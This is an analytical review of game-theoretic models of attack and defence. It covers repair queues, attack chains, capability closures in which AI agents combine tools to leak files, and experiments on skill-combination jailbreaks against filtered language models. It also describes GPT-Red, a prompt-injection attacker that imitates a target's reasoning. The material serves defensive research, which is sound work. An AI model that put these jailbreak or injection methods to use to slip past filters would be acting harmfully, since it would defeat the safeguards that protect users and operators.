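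### When new weaknesses keep arriving

In several models from 2026, new weaknesses keep joining a queue for repair, so better discovery can simply lengthen the wait. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models an organisation that gets worse at sorting and prioritising reports when overloaded, and concludes that faster discovery isn't enough on its own.

Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, model AI speeding up both sides equally. In their example, making everything four times faster leaves the typical number of open weaknesses unchanged but raises successful attacks from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. Attacks rise because new weaknesses also arrive four times faster, at 20 per unit of time instead of 5, and attackers exploit about 41% of them in both cases. If the defender alone fails to speed up, the share rises to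 66%. The increase in attacks depends heavily on whether AI makes weaknesses appear faster, and AI could also help developers write code with fewer of them.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) adds attackers who attract other attackers, for example when word of a working method spreads. The number of attackers using a weakness then grows exponentially until the defender repairs it. The average number of attacks per weakness stays finite only if the growth rate is lower than both the defender's discovery rate and its spare repair capacity, which is the repair rate minus the rate at which new weaknesses arrive. A defender with a fixed total capacity does best to make these two equal, because the lower one limits how much growth the defence can withstand.

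In the main example, the number of attackers grows at a rate of 0.15, the discovery rate is 0.25, and the spare repair capacity is 0.20. Each weakness suffers 34 attacks on average. Doubling both sides' capabilities raises the discovery rate to 0.50 and the spare capacity to 1.20, but it also raises attacker growth to 0.55. The average number of attacks per weakness then becomes infinite, because a few weaknesses stay open long enough to attract enormous numbers of attackers.

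Growth more than triples because Cosandal and colleagues double the rate at which attackers recruit others, from 0.4 to 0.8, but keep 0.25 as the rate at which attackers finish and leave. If AI also doubled this second rate, growth would be 0.30 and the average would stay finite. The example shows that an equal speed-up can overwhelm a defender, but not that it usually will.

The model may also be too optimistic because it assumes that very long repair times are exponentially rare. Yun and colleagues found many more long delays in data on open-source software than this assumption allows. If delays follow the kind of distribution they fitted, any sustained exponential growth in attackers makes the average infinite, however fast the typical repair is. But real interest in a weakness doesn't grow forever. In a second version of the model, attackers' ability to attract others fades with time,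 and the average is always finite.

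## Attacks that need several capabilities together

An attack that needs several steps, or several capabilities at once, can fail at any of them. The defender no longer has to cover every combination and may need to block only one step. How much this helps depends on what happens after a detection and whether the defender knows which capabilities are dangerous together.

### Chains and retries

Suppose an attack has *k* steps in a row and the defence catches each step with probability *d*, independently of the others. The attacker succeeds with probability $(1-d)^k$. In the earlier example of ten steps that each work 90% of the time, *d* is 10% and the attacker succeeds about 35% of the time.

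Chains also change how a defender should allocate effort. A newspaper with one unit of effort to guard ten interchangeable disguises has to spread it evenly, because readers will use whichever disguise is guarded least. If it spreads the unit over the ten steps of a chain, it gets the 10% detection and 35% success just described. If it puts the whole unit on one step, it stops every attack, because every attack must pass through that step. Even if detection can't exceed 90% at any step, putting 0.9 on one step and 0.1 on another cuts the attacker's success rate to 9%.

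These figures allow the attacker a single attempt. Five attempts at the whole chain raise the chance of success from 35% to 88%. Most attackers don't have to start over when a step fails, though. An intruder who has found a password, for example, still has it if the next step fails. If the attacker can try each step twice, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole chain 90% of the time. With unlimited retries the attack always succeeds, after about 11 tries in total on average.

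Detection therefore has to end the campaign, not just the step. Let *e* be the probability that a detection does so, for example because the defender bans the account or removes the intruder from the network. Otherwise the attacker repeats the step. The chance of completing the chain is then

$$\left(\frac{1-d}{1-d+de}\right)^k$$

For ten steps with 10% detection at each, this gives:

| Detections that end the campaign | Attacker's success |
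|---|---|
| All | 35% |
| Half | 58% |
| One in ten | 90% |
| None | 100% |

To limit the attacker's chance of success to 5%, the defender needs to detect 26% of attempts at each step if every detection ends the campaign, and 78% if only one in ten does. Chatbots are probably near the bottom of the table, since a blocked user can rephrase the request or open another account. A company that finds an intruder in its network can change the passwords and restore its systems to a clean state, but this only works if someone reads the alarm before the intruder has finished.

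The formula also holds only if the steps fail independently. If one blind spot hides all ten steps from the detector, an attack that gets past the first step gets past the rest, so with a 10% detection rate the attacker succeeds 90% of the time.

### Weakest links and best shots

Economists distinguish similar cases when they study how people's efforts combine. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian uses a city under attack to illustrate three cases from earlier work by Jack Hirshleifer. Under total effort, the strength of the city wall depends on the sum of the builders' work. Under weakest link, it depends on the wall's lowest point. Under best shot, the city has several walls and only the highest one matters.

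When an attacker can choose freely among disguises, the defender is in the weakest-link position, because security depends on the disguise the defender is worst at detecting. If an attack instead requires a chain of ten steps, blocking one step completely is enough to stop it even when the other nine are poorly defended, which puts the defender in the best-shot position.

*Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) models a weakest-link defender, who must hold every front against an attacker who needs only one. Even if the defender has an advantage on each front, the defender's payoff is zero when there are many fronts. In equilibrium, the defender sometimes surrenders without making any effort. The defender faces the same arithmetic as an attacker who must complete every step of a chain. A defender who holds each front 90% of the time holds all of ten fronts only 35% of the time.

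If the attacker can retry without penalty, a chain becomes this kind of contest again, because each attempt is another front the defender must hold. The defender stops a single attempt at the ten-step chain 65% of the time, but stops all five attempts only 12% of the time.

When several organisations share a best-shot defence, each has a reason to leave the work to the others. For example, an attack on an AI agent may pass through the systems of a model developer, a tool maker and the company that uses the agent, and any of them could stop it. In Varian's model, only the party with the most to gain per unit of cost makes an effort under best shot. Under weakest link, everybody's effort counts, but the least motivated party sets the level for all. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested these incentives on people in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*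 and, as expected, found the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot. Each defender may therefore expect somebody else to stop the attacks that are easiest to stop in theory.

Varian concludes that if one party can do the whole job, a fine for failures should fall on whoever can prevent them most cheaply. When every party must do its part, he argues, making the parties pay for all failures doesn't in general produce the right effort, and courts should instead penalise anyone who falls below a standard of due care.

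Varian also sketches a contest in which the system's reliability depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If effort costs the defender less than the attacker, relative to what is at stake, the attacker gives up. If it costs the attacker less, the defender has to go all out, while the attacker makes just enough effort to keep the defender doing so. This second outcome doesn't follow from Varian's assumptions. He assumes diminishing returns to net effort, so each unit of the attacker's effort does more damage than the one before, and the attacker would do best either to stay out or to go all out as well.

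### Rules and closures

In a chain, the attacker takes one step after another. The leak by two agents, one that can read private files and one that can send messages, differs because it needs both capabilities at once. Spera represents such cases with a directed hypergraph, whose arrows, unlike those of an ordinary graph, can start from several points together. Each arrow means that whoever holds all the capabilities at its start also gains those at its end.

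Suppose the crossword newspaper uses AI agents in its office, and two rules apply:

| Capabilities held together | What they make possible |
|---|---|
| Reading private files and sending messages outside | Leaking tomorrow's solution |
| Downloading programs and running programs | Sending messages outside |

The closure of a set of capabilities is everything that the set eventually makes possible. It can be computed by starting with the capabilities in hand, applying every rule whose conditions they meet, adding the results, and repeating until nothing new appears. For example, an agent that can read files, download programs and run them becomes able to send messages outside in the first pass and to leak the files in the second, although nobody gave it a messaging tool. Spera's program keeps a count of each rule's missing conditions, so the computation grows only in proportion to the size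 of the rulebook.

*Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) shows that these rules are equivalent to the simplest form of Datalog, a language from database research. Established Datalog methods can update an audit when a tool changes, without redoing it from scratch. If a change affects 10 capabilities out of 1,000, the upper bound on the work falls roughly a hundredfold.

Spera's small proof that safety doesn't compose can be stated precisely using closures. Its only rule is that $u_1$ and $u_2$ together produce the forbidden result *f*. The closures of $\{u_1\}$ and $\{u_2\}$ add nothing, so both sets are safe, but the closure of their union, $\{u_1,u_2\}$, contains *f*.

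This can't happen if every rule has a single condition. Anything the combined set can reach then traces back through a chain of rules to one starting capability, and an agent with that capability could have reached it alone. How often real tools combine into something dangerous has to be measured. Spera found joint requirements of some kind in 42.6% of 900 recorded sequences of tool use, though most were unrelated to safety.

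### Breaking every unsafe set

Taking capabilities away never makes a safe set unsafe. A defender can therefore describe all the dangers by listing the minimal unsafe sets, which allow a forbidden result but stop doing so if any one member goes. In the newspaper's office there are two, apart from the leak itself:

- reading files and sending messages
- reading files, downloading programs and running programs

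A group of agents is unsafe exactly when their pooled capabilities include one of these sets in full. The defender has to block at least one capability in every set, because the attacker needs only one complete set.

Removing access to private files would break both sets, but the newspaper presumably wants its agents to read files. If it keeps that access, it has to remove messaging and either downloading or running programs. It could also break a rule instead of removing a capability, for example by having a person approve every outgoing message from an agent that has read private files. Both unsafe sets rely on the same final rule, so this would break both if the person notices the leak.

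The number of minimal unsafe sets is a poor guide to how many capabilities the defender must remove. Suppose a forbidden result requires ten ingredients, and the attacker can get each one from either of two capabilities. There are then 1,024 minimal unsafe sets, but the defender can block them all by removing the two capabilities that supply any one ingredient. If any two of ten capabilities are enough for the attack, there are only 45 minimal unsafe sets, but the defender has to remove nine capabilities.

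Finding the fewest capabilities to remove so that every unsafe set is broken is the hitting set problem. It is NP-hard, and the time needed by every known method can grow exponentially with the number of capabilities. A simple shortcut is to keep removing whichever capability appears in the most unbroken sets, but this can remove more than necessary even in small cases. Suppose email, chat and a web form can each leak the contents of a shared drive, and each can also leak one private store of its own, such as email's address book. There are then six unsafe pairs. The shortcut removes the shared drive first because it appears in three pairs, more than any other capability. The three remaining pairs then need one removal each, for a total of four. Removing email, chat and the web form instead breaks all six pairs with three removals.

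For an office with 20 capabilities, a computer can try all of the roughly one million subsets. In large systems, the attacker also faces a hard problem, because finding the smallest unsafe set is NP-hard.

Deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set takes only a few closures, one to check that the whole set is unsafe and one for each member to check that the set becomes safe without it. For reading, downloading and running, that makes four quick computations. Spera wrongly claims that this decision is hard (coNP-complete), and Spera's Datalog paper repeats the claim. The hard problems are listing all the minimal unsafe sets, which can be extremely numerous, and choosing the cheapest way to break them.

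### The claim of diminishing gains

A more serious mistake is Spera's claimed theorem that the gain from a set of capabilities, measured by how much the set enlarges the closure, is submodular. This would mean that adding a capability to a larger set never brings a greater gain than adding it to a smaller set contained in it.

The three-element example from the same paper is a counterexample. An agent that starts with nothing gains one capability from receiving $u_2$, but an agent that already holds $u_1$ gains two, because *f* comes with it, so the contribution of $u_2$ doubles instead of diminishing. Spera's proof relies on a general theorem about the size of closures. That theorem can't hold as stated there, because the example satisfies all its conditions but not its conclusion.

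The claim supports a guarantee for greedy selection, in which an agent repeatedly acquires whichever capability adds the most at that moment. If gains are submodular, greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible total. It can do far worse when some gains require several capabilities together. Suppose A and B unlock nothing separately but 100 other capabilities together, while C unlocks one capability on its own and D unlocks another. A greedy agent with two choices picks C and D and ends up with four capabilities, whereas A and B would have given it 102. An auditor who ranks tools by what each adds alone will overlook the dangerous pair, A and B, for the same reason.

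The same example is a counterexample to another of Spera's results, that any safe new capability which enlarges the closure must have been the only missing condition of some rule. If the agent starts with no capabilities, adding $u_1$ is safe, but the only rule was missing two conditions. Spera uses this result to prove that a proposed safety audit lists every capability an agent could safely acquire, or at least a starting point on the way to it. The proof therefore no longer guarantees that the audit is complete, though the audit also ranks capabilities by their gain, which may catch some that it would otherwise miss.

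*Safety as Computation* (2026), which builds on the same framework, still cites the gain as submodular. *Capability-Gated Planning* (2026), which is about choosing experiments, gets this right. In its setting, preparatory steps add nothing until the last one makes the decisive experiment possible, so gains rise along the series. The usual guarantees for greedy planning therefore don't apply, and a planner that looks only one step ahead can do worse than the best plan by an arbitrarily large factor.

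The mistakes don't affect the closure computation, the proof that safety doesn't compose, or the test for groups of agents. A defender can still use closures to check any proposed set of tools, but can't rely on the greedy guarantee to decide which tools to check first.

### Attack trees and attack graphs

Security researchers used rules of this kind long before AI agents existed. *Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis* (Khakpour and Parker, 2022) cites Weiss (1991) for attack trees and Sheyner and colleagues (2002) for attack graphs. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and splits it into smaller goals, and the attacker must achieve either all of these or any one of them. An attack–defence tree adds the defender's countermeasures.

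The newspaper leak can be drawn as a small tree. The attacker needs to read the files and either get a messaging tool or download and run a program. Suppose the chances of success are 80% for reading, 30% for getting a messaging tool, 70% for downloading and 60% for running. The program route works 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the time, so the attacker prefers it, and the whole attack works 0.8 × 0.42 = about 34% of the time. Halving the chance of reading the files would halve that total, but halving the chance of getting a messaging tool would change nothing, because the attacker wasn't going to use one.

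People usually draw attack trees at least partly by hand, but programs can generate attack graphs from a description of a network. Khakpour and Parker use MulVAL, a program from 2005 whose rules have the same logical form as Spera's. In one of their examples, five facts about a network together give an intruder write access to a file server. The graph shows every route that such rules allow from the intruder's starting position to the goal.

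### An equilibrium on a small graph

A tree or graph shows the possible routes, but the attacker's choice among them depends on where the defender is looking, which makes it a game. Suppose an intruder wants tomorrow's crossword solution from the newspaper's archive. One route goes through the website and a shared drive, and the other goes directly from an editor's laptop. The newspaper can watch one place at a time. Watching the drive catches 90% of the intruders who pass through it, and watching the laptop catches 60%. The intruder's chances of success are then:

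| | Route through the drive | Route through the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper watches the drive | 10% | 100% |
| Newspaper watches the laptop | 100% | 40% |

As with the two crossword filters, the newspaper does best by choosing at random which route to watch. If it watches the drive 40% of the time and the laptop 60% of the time, an attack by either route succeeds 64% of the time, which is the value of the game.

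Adding a third, separate route that is as easy to watch as the drive would raise the value to 74%. Removing the laptop's direct link to the archive, so that everyone has to go through the drive, would cut the value to 10%. This change helps the newspaper far more than choosing the best watching schedule for the original network.

For larger graphs, linear programming, a standard method for optimising under constraints, can find the defender's mix by minimising the highest value of any route. With one inspection at a time, the chance of being caught on a route is the sum of the chances at each place along it. The attacker's safest route against a given mix is therefore the shortest path through the graph, with those chances as lengths. Standard methods find this path quickly, so the program doesn't have to list every route.

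Steps shared by many attack routes help the defender in the same way as transfer. Suppose an attack has ten stages and the attacker chooses between two places at each, which makes 1,024 routes. A defender who picks one of the two places at a single stage at random, and watches it perfectly, catches half of all attackers. In the game without transfer, one unit of effort spread over 1,024 combinations would stop about 0.1% of attackers.

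### When the defender sees only part of the attack

Real defenders miss many of an intruder's actions, because monitoring everything would cost too much or because their tools can't detect some of them. In the ten-step chain, a defender who can see only five of the steps lets through 59% of attacks instead of 35%, even if every detection ends the campaign.

Khakpour and Parker model this as a turn-based game in which each action succeeds with some probability. The attacker sees all the defender's moves, but the defender sees only part of what the attacker does. Assuming the attacker sees every move is cautious, since a defence that works against such an attacker also works against one who sees less.

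Such games are hard to solve, so Khakpour and Parker convert theirs into one in which both sides see everything, then give it to an existing program for checking strategies. The program can check, for example, whether the defender can keep the probability of a break-in below 10% whatever the attacker does. The conversion is valid only for certain kinds of question, and only if the events that trigger the defender's responses are visible. They prove that, within those limits, the defender can carry out the resulting strategy without seeing the hidden moves.

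In a test on a real network, the conversion made the analysis significantly faster. The probabilities in the graph come from public severity scores for known vulnerabilities. These scores only roughly indicate how often an attack succeeds, so an answer such as "below 10%" is no more precise than the scores.

### Equilibria as advice to AI agents

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, give this kind of analysis to AI agents while the agents work. A language model reads an agent's logs and draws an attack graph. A program then computes an equilibrium on the graph, and a language model briefly summarizes the result for the agent. Drawing the graph by hand used to be the slow part of the analysis. The generated graphs had 6 to 15 points, included 70–90% of the points that human experts had marked, and cost less than a hundredth as much.

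The underlying game assumes that an attacker is already in the network and moves towards the target at random intervals, while the defender inspects one place at a time. In the experiments, the attacker takes two steps on average between inspections. If there is one place between the attacker's starting point and the target, the paper's formula gives a 20% chance that the attacker is still at the start, a 40% chance that they have reached the middle, and a 40% chance that they have reached the target. The best inspection therefore catches the attacker only 40% of the time. Inspecting twice as often halves the chance that the attacker has already reached the target, to 20%.

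In 44 test runs against one long-known vulnerability, attacking agents succeeded 42.9% of the time with a digest and 20.0% without one. The cost per success fell from $0.32 to $0.12. With so few runs, a difference of this size could be due to chance. The paper gives the improvement as 2.15-fold in one place and 3.21-fold in another. Most of its authors work for Alias Robotics, the company that develops the agent software.

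It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from game theory. The main comparison is between agents with and without a digest, and a clear summary of what an agent has already tried might help even without an equilibrium analysis. A fairer test would give the agents that now get no digest one of the same length, with the equilibrium left out.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also ran matches between teams, each with one attacking and one defending agent. Teams whose agents shared a graph beat teams without guidance by 52.4% to 28.6% in one exercise. In another, they beat teams whose agents had separate graphs by 55% to 15%. The second result suggests that a defender benefits from seeing the attacker's map of the network. A company that tests its own systems can give its defenders that map, while an outside attacker has to work out the defences by probing.

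## Experiments that combine skills against filtered language models

Wu and colleagues also tested their attack on real language models protected by a filter. The experiments define intent, skill and combination as the game does, so their results can be compared with its predictions. However, the defence stayed the same throughout, and most of the models are now out of date.

### The attack and the defence

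The intents are 100 harmful requests, ten in each of ten categories, from the public *JailbreakBench* collection (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024). All requests count equally, which is the worst mix for the defender in the game without transfer. The attacker has ten skills, and a language model writes the disguised requests.

The attacker first tries each combination on the target model five times per intent and records how often the model refuses. The attacker then makes 20 new attempts per intent with the combinations that the model refused least often. With ten single skills, this takes 7,000 requests per model.

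This is a rough version of the best response in the game. The attacker probes without the filter, so it finds the skills that the model alone refuses least, but the model and filter together may handle other skills worse. Five attempts per skill also give a noisy estimate. If the model answered 78% of requests whatever the skill, about three of the ten skills would pass all five probes by chance. Wu and colleagues point out that an attacker who also learned from the filter could do better.

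The defence consists of the model's own refusals and a filter that checks both the request and the response. The filter is Meta's Llama-3-70B model with instructions written by Chao and colleagues. In their test of 300 cases, its labels matched the majority vote of three human experts 90.7% of the time. It missed 5.5% of the harmful cases and wrongly flagged 11.6% of the others.

The filter model may be much worse at recognising indirect help. Wu and colleagues told the same model the attacker's intent and asked it to rate how much each answer would help. It agreed with human labels only 47% of the time and refused nearly half of the rating requests. As a filter, it has to judge answers without being told the intent.

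### What counts as success

They instead chose OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the rater. It scores how well each answer serves the attacker's intent, from 1 (no help) to 5 (fully helpful). When any score above 1 counted as helpful, its ratings matched human labels in 89% of 600 cases. It rated 12% of the unhelpful answers as helpful and 9% of the helpful ones as unhelpful. Half of the cases paired an answer with the wrong request, which should usually be easy to spot, so agreement on the harder cases was probably lower.

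Two scores combine the filter with the rater. Let $F_j$ be 1 if attempt *j* passes the filter and 0 otherwise, and let $R_j$ be its rating. Over *n* attempts,

$$\text{success}=\frac1n\sum_j F_j\,\mathbf 1[R_j>1],\qquad \text{usefulness}=\frac1n\sum_j F_j\,(R_j-1)$$

The success score is the share of attempts that pass the filter and help at least slightly. The usefulness score runs from 0 to 4 and gives more credit for better answers. (The paper lists the filter's labels in an order that would count only blocked attempts, but its explanation makes the intended meaning clear.)

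A rating of 2, "slightly helpful, vague or indirect", is enough to count as a success, so a success score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of the attempts produced working instructions. But the experiment also cut answers off at 150 tokens, or roughly 110 words, which limited how useful they could be. The scores are averaged over attempts, so they don't show for how many of the 100 intents an attacker would get something useful at least once in 20 tries, or how much an attacker could piece together from several partial answers.

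### Results on models from 2023 to 2025

The main comparison uses models that are now history. Llama-2, Vicuna and the tested version of GPT-3.5 date from 2023, and the tested version of GPT-4 from January 2024. These are the success scores:

| Attack | Llama-2 | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| GCG | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Fixed template | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
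| Random search | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Single skills, chosen by probing | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

PAIR has a language model repeatedly revise the request based on the target's answers. GCG and random search look for text that makes the target less likely to refuse.

The skill-based attack had the highest success score on three of the four models, but its successful answers were less useful. Dividing the usefulness score by the success score and adding 1 gives the average rating of a successful answer. On GPT-4 this was about 2.5 out of 5 for the skill-based attack and 3.7 for random search. Random search also had a higher usefulness score than the skill-based attack on Llama-2 (0.50 against 0.29), as did every older method except the fixed template on Vicuna. Wu and colleagues treat the success score as primary because it matches the all-or-nothing payoff in their theory and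 is less subjective. A real attacker who needs detailed help might prefer to rank the attacks by usefulness score.

The filter also puts the older methods at a disadvantage. All five attacks were prepared on unfiltered models and then run against filtered ones. Chao and colleagues warn that such tests give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve by adapting to the defence. The older methods would probably have gained more from adapting, because they tend to produce openly harmful answers, which this filter is good at catching.

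Some of the successful requests may not have needed a disguise. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) sent the 100 requests to models without any attack. Older models answered a considerable share and newer ones still answered some, possibly because current safety policies no longer forbid everything on the list. Wu and colleagues give no score for undisguised requests, so their results don't show how much the skills added.

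They also attacked two models from April 2025, using only single skills. The success score was 0.48 on GPT-4.1 and 0.41 on Llama-4 Maverick. On a second collection of 100 harmful requests, the scores were 0.61 and 0.58. They did not test the four older methods on these models, so the results don't show which attack works best on them. GPT-4.1 also rated the answers, including its own.

Even these models are well behind those of late 2026. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company withdrew the tested version of GPT-4 in March 2026 and scheduled the tested version of GPT-3.5 for removal in September. GPT-5, which came out after GPT-4.1, is due to be withdrawn on 11 December. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is much later than any model in the experiment. The scores therefore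 can't be used to estimate how often disguised requests succeed today.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with eleven known jailbreak techniques. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one. The three smaller models averaged a rise of about 21 percentage points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged almost no rise. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack.

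That could be real robustness, but Maple and colleagues also suggest that the models may have misunderstood the altered requests, or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, whatever it asked for. In the second case, the disguise reveals the attack, as a homemade cipher would at the crossword chatbot. The automated judges tended to label safe answers as unsafe, and these errors may have contributed too. The benchmark averages over fixed techniques and doesn't look for each model's weak points, so an attacker who probes first could do considerably better than these figures.

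### More skills, and pairs of skills

Wu and colleagues tested how the attack scales against GPT-3.5. The success score rose from 0.20 when the attacker had 2 single skills to 0.31 with 5 and 0.45 with 10, and reached 0.50 with pairs of skills. They took this as confirmation that attackers gain from having more skills and from combining them.

The gain from single skills to pairs is small enough to be chance. If all 2,000 attempts in the second stage were independent, each score would have a standard error of about 0.01. If the 20 attempts at each intent always succeeded or failed together, the standard error would be about 0.05, as large as the gain. The rise from 0.20 to 0.45 is too large to be chance, though it may have another cause.

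In the game without transfer, the attacker's success is 1 − *b*/*N*, where *N* is the number of combinations and *b* depends on the defence budget and the mix of intents. Even an undetected answer can be useless, so a fair comparison needs a ceiling *U*:

$$U\left(1-\frac{b}{N}\right)$$

With *U* at about 0.51 and *b* at about 1.22, the curve passes through the measured scores for two skills and for pairs if the attacker tried all 45 pairs. The paper doesn't report how many pairs the attacker tried. Probing all 45 would have taken 22,500 requests, compared with 5,000 for ten single skills.

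| Attacker's options | Measured success | Formula | Attempts stopped under the formula | Model's refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 skills | 0.20 | 0.20 (fitted) | 61% | 42% |
| 5 skills | 0.31 | 0.39 | 24% | 35% |
| 10 skills | 0.45 | 0.45 | 12% | 22% |
| Pairs | 0.50 | 0.50 (fitted) | 3% | 20% |

The formula predicts the score for ten skills correctly and misses the score for five by 0.08, but this isn't much of a test because two of the four scores were used to fit it. The last two columns show a bigger problem. In every row but the first, the model alone refused more requests than the formula predicts the model and the filter would stop together. The formula therefore can't be right about why the attacker's success rises, even though its curve has roughly the right shape.

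### Why this doesn't test the equilibrium

In the formula, the attacker's success rises with the number of skills because the defender has to spread a fixed budget more thinly. In these experiments, GPT-3.5 and the filter stayed the same whether the attacker had two skills or ten. A longer list gave the attacker a better chance of finding a skill that the defence already handled badly.

A similar curve can arise with no budget at all. Suppose that disguises vary at random in how well they work, from 0 up to 0.55, with most of them near the bottom, and that the attacker always finds the best one available. For one such distribution, the expected score with *n* options is

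$$0.55\times\frac{3n}{3n+10}$$

which gives 0.21, 0.33, 0.41 and 0.51 for the four cases. This fits the measurements about as well as the equilibrium formula does, although the defender in it never makes a decision.

Another result from the same experiments counts against both curves. In the 2025 version, Wu and colleagues report the score from the probing stage alone, before the attacker concentrates on anything. On GPT-3.5, with all ten skills, that score was 0.35, higher than the 0.20 and 0.31 the attacker achieved by concentrating on the best of two and the best of five.

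If the smaller sets had been typical of the ten skills, an attacker who picked from them at random should also have scored about 0.35. They probably contained skills that work worse than average, but the paper doesn't identify them. With typical sets, the number of skills would account for at most 0.10 of the 0.25 rise. Repeating the experiment with many random sets of two and five would show how much of the rise comes from the number of skills.

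### Uneven defences and the deception test

The probing scores also help to judge how far the defences were from the game's optimum. At the optimum, the attacker gains nothing from knowing the weak points, but in the experiment this knowledge helped the attacker a good deal. The table below shows the success scores for three ways of choosing among the ten skills. The first column follows from the deception test, in which Wu and colleagues made the attacker use the skills that had been best defended during probing.

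| Target | Best-defended skills | All skills equally | Weak points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Vicuna | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.52 |

For GPT-3.5, the theory predicts that evening out the defence would hold the attacker to about 0.35 instead of 0.45, if the defender could move protection freely from strong skills to weak ones and answers were equally useful under every skill. Testing this would require retuning the model or the filter and then letting the attacker probe again, which the experiment could have included.

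The percentage fall from the last column to the first ranges from 40% on GPT-4 to 71% on GPT-3.5. The newer models gave similar results. For the main collection, success fell by 60% on GPT-4.1 and 66% on Llama-4. For the second, it fell by 41% on GPT-4.1 and 54% on Llama-4. Across all the tests, the success and usefulness scores fell by 35 to 71%. These falls measure what successful deception would be worth, not whether attackers can be deceived.

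Part of the benefit doesn't require deception. An attacker who learns nothing from probing, or distrusts what it finds, can still use all the skills equally and get the scores in the middle column. Making probing useless would lower the score on GPT-4 from 0.52 to 0.42, about half of the total fall, and would account for roughly a third of the fall on GPT-3.5. A defender might achieve this by limiting how often one user can probe.

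The test also added no protection to the decoys. On GPT-4, their existing protection was weak enough that 31% of attempts still produced something useful, even when the attacker was steered entirely to the defender's strongest points.

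## Experiments that train defences on known skills

Wu and colleagues never retrained the defence in their experiments, so the results can't show how far protection against one combination carries over to others. Measuring that requires training a defence on some attacks and testing it on different ones. Such experiments bear on *G*, the total protection that one unit of effort can give. If the defender's budget doesn't grow, *G* has to grow with the number of combinations for the defender to keep up.

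### A dictionary of attack skills

Many jailbreaks that look new may be old skills in new combinations. *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, by Mahavir Dabas and colleagues, tests this idea on attacks from 32 papers that appeared between November 2022 and November 2024. Dabas and colleagues compared plain harmful requests with their disguised versions and extracted 16,901 skills, each with a name and a definition. Many overlapped, so they compressed them into a dictionary of about 397 basic skills.

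The method, sparse dictionary learning, represents each skill as a list of numbers, so that similar skills get similar lists. A program then looks for a limited set of basic entries from which it can approximately rebuild every list. If *x* is a skill and $d_1, d_2, \dots$ are the entries, it looks for weights such that

$$x\approx\sum_j w_j\,d_j,\qquad\text{with most of the } w_j \text{ equal to zero}$$

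"Sparse" refers to the zeros. Without that restriction, the program could rebuild almost anything by mixing hundreds of entries, so success would mean little. In the crossword example, "haiku" might come out as a lot of "verse" and a little "strict length limit", so the dictionary wouldn't need a separate entry for it. This partly answers the question of what counts as a separate skill. It also reduces the number of possible pairs from about 143 million, for 16,901 skills, to 78,606, for 397.

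Dabas and colleagues tested whether old skills explain later attacks by building the dictionary only from attacks dated before 15 August 2024. They could rebuild the skills in later attacks with good accuracy, from an average of five to seven entries each. Reconstruction improved as the dictionary drew on more attacks and then levelled off, which they take as a sign that new attacks contain less and less that is new.

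However, the later attacks all date from within about three and a half months of the cutoff, and researchers who publish attacks read each other's papers. Someone working in secret might stray further from the known skills. The plateau also shows only that more attacks of the same kind stopped improving the dictionary. A truly new skill would show up in the parts of an attack that the dictionary can't rebuild.

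### Training on combinations

Even a short dictionary of 397 entries allows about 5 trillion combinations of six, so a defender still depends on protection carrying over from the combinations used in training to the rest.

Dabas and colleagues tested this by training two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B, on harmful requests disguised with mixtures of skills from the dictionary. The trained models gave fewer harmful answers to unseen attacks than models trained with other methods, without a sharp rise in refusals of harmless requests. One of the trained models also resisted most families of attack better than o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, and wrongly refused requests at a similar rate.

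A training set can hold only a tiny fraction of 5 trillion combinations, so much of this robustness must come from transfer. *G* is therefore well above 1 for these attacks. But transfer from single skills to combinations was incomplete. Training on more of the dictionary made the models more robust, but defences against single tricks were not enough to resist elaborate multi-step attacks, which required training on deeper combinations. The favourable case in which work on each skill fully carries over to every pair that contains it therefore looks too optimistic.

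Researchers could test whether *G* grows as fast as the number of combinations by keeping the amount of training fixed, giving the attacker more skills, and looking each time for the combination left out of training that the defence handles worst.

Transfer can be broad on average. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) presents a defence that adjusts the strength of selected attention heads, components that a language model uses to relate words to each other. After training on undisguised harmful requests, requests in human-written jailbreak templates and requests altered by the automated attack GCG, it rejected 96.6% of attacks. When the only harmful examples in training were undisguised requests, it still rejected 96.4%. In both cases, it wrongly refused about 10% of requests on a test designed to provoke wrongful refusals.

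These are averages, though, and could hide a type of attack that the defence handles badly.

### A skill that the defence has never met

An example from OpenAI shows how badly a defence can do against a new skill. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to attack AI agents by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. During training, the attacking model discovered that it could use text that imitates the target's own reasoning. GPT-5.1, which had substantial robustness training but not against such a strong automated attacker, resisted only 5.2% of these imitations in one test. GPT-5.6, which trained on attacks from GPT-Red, resisted 95.9%.

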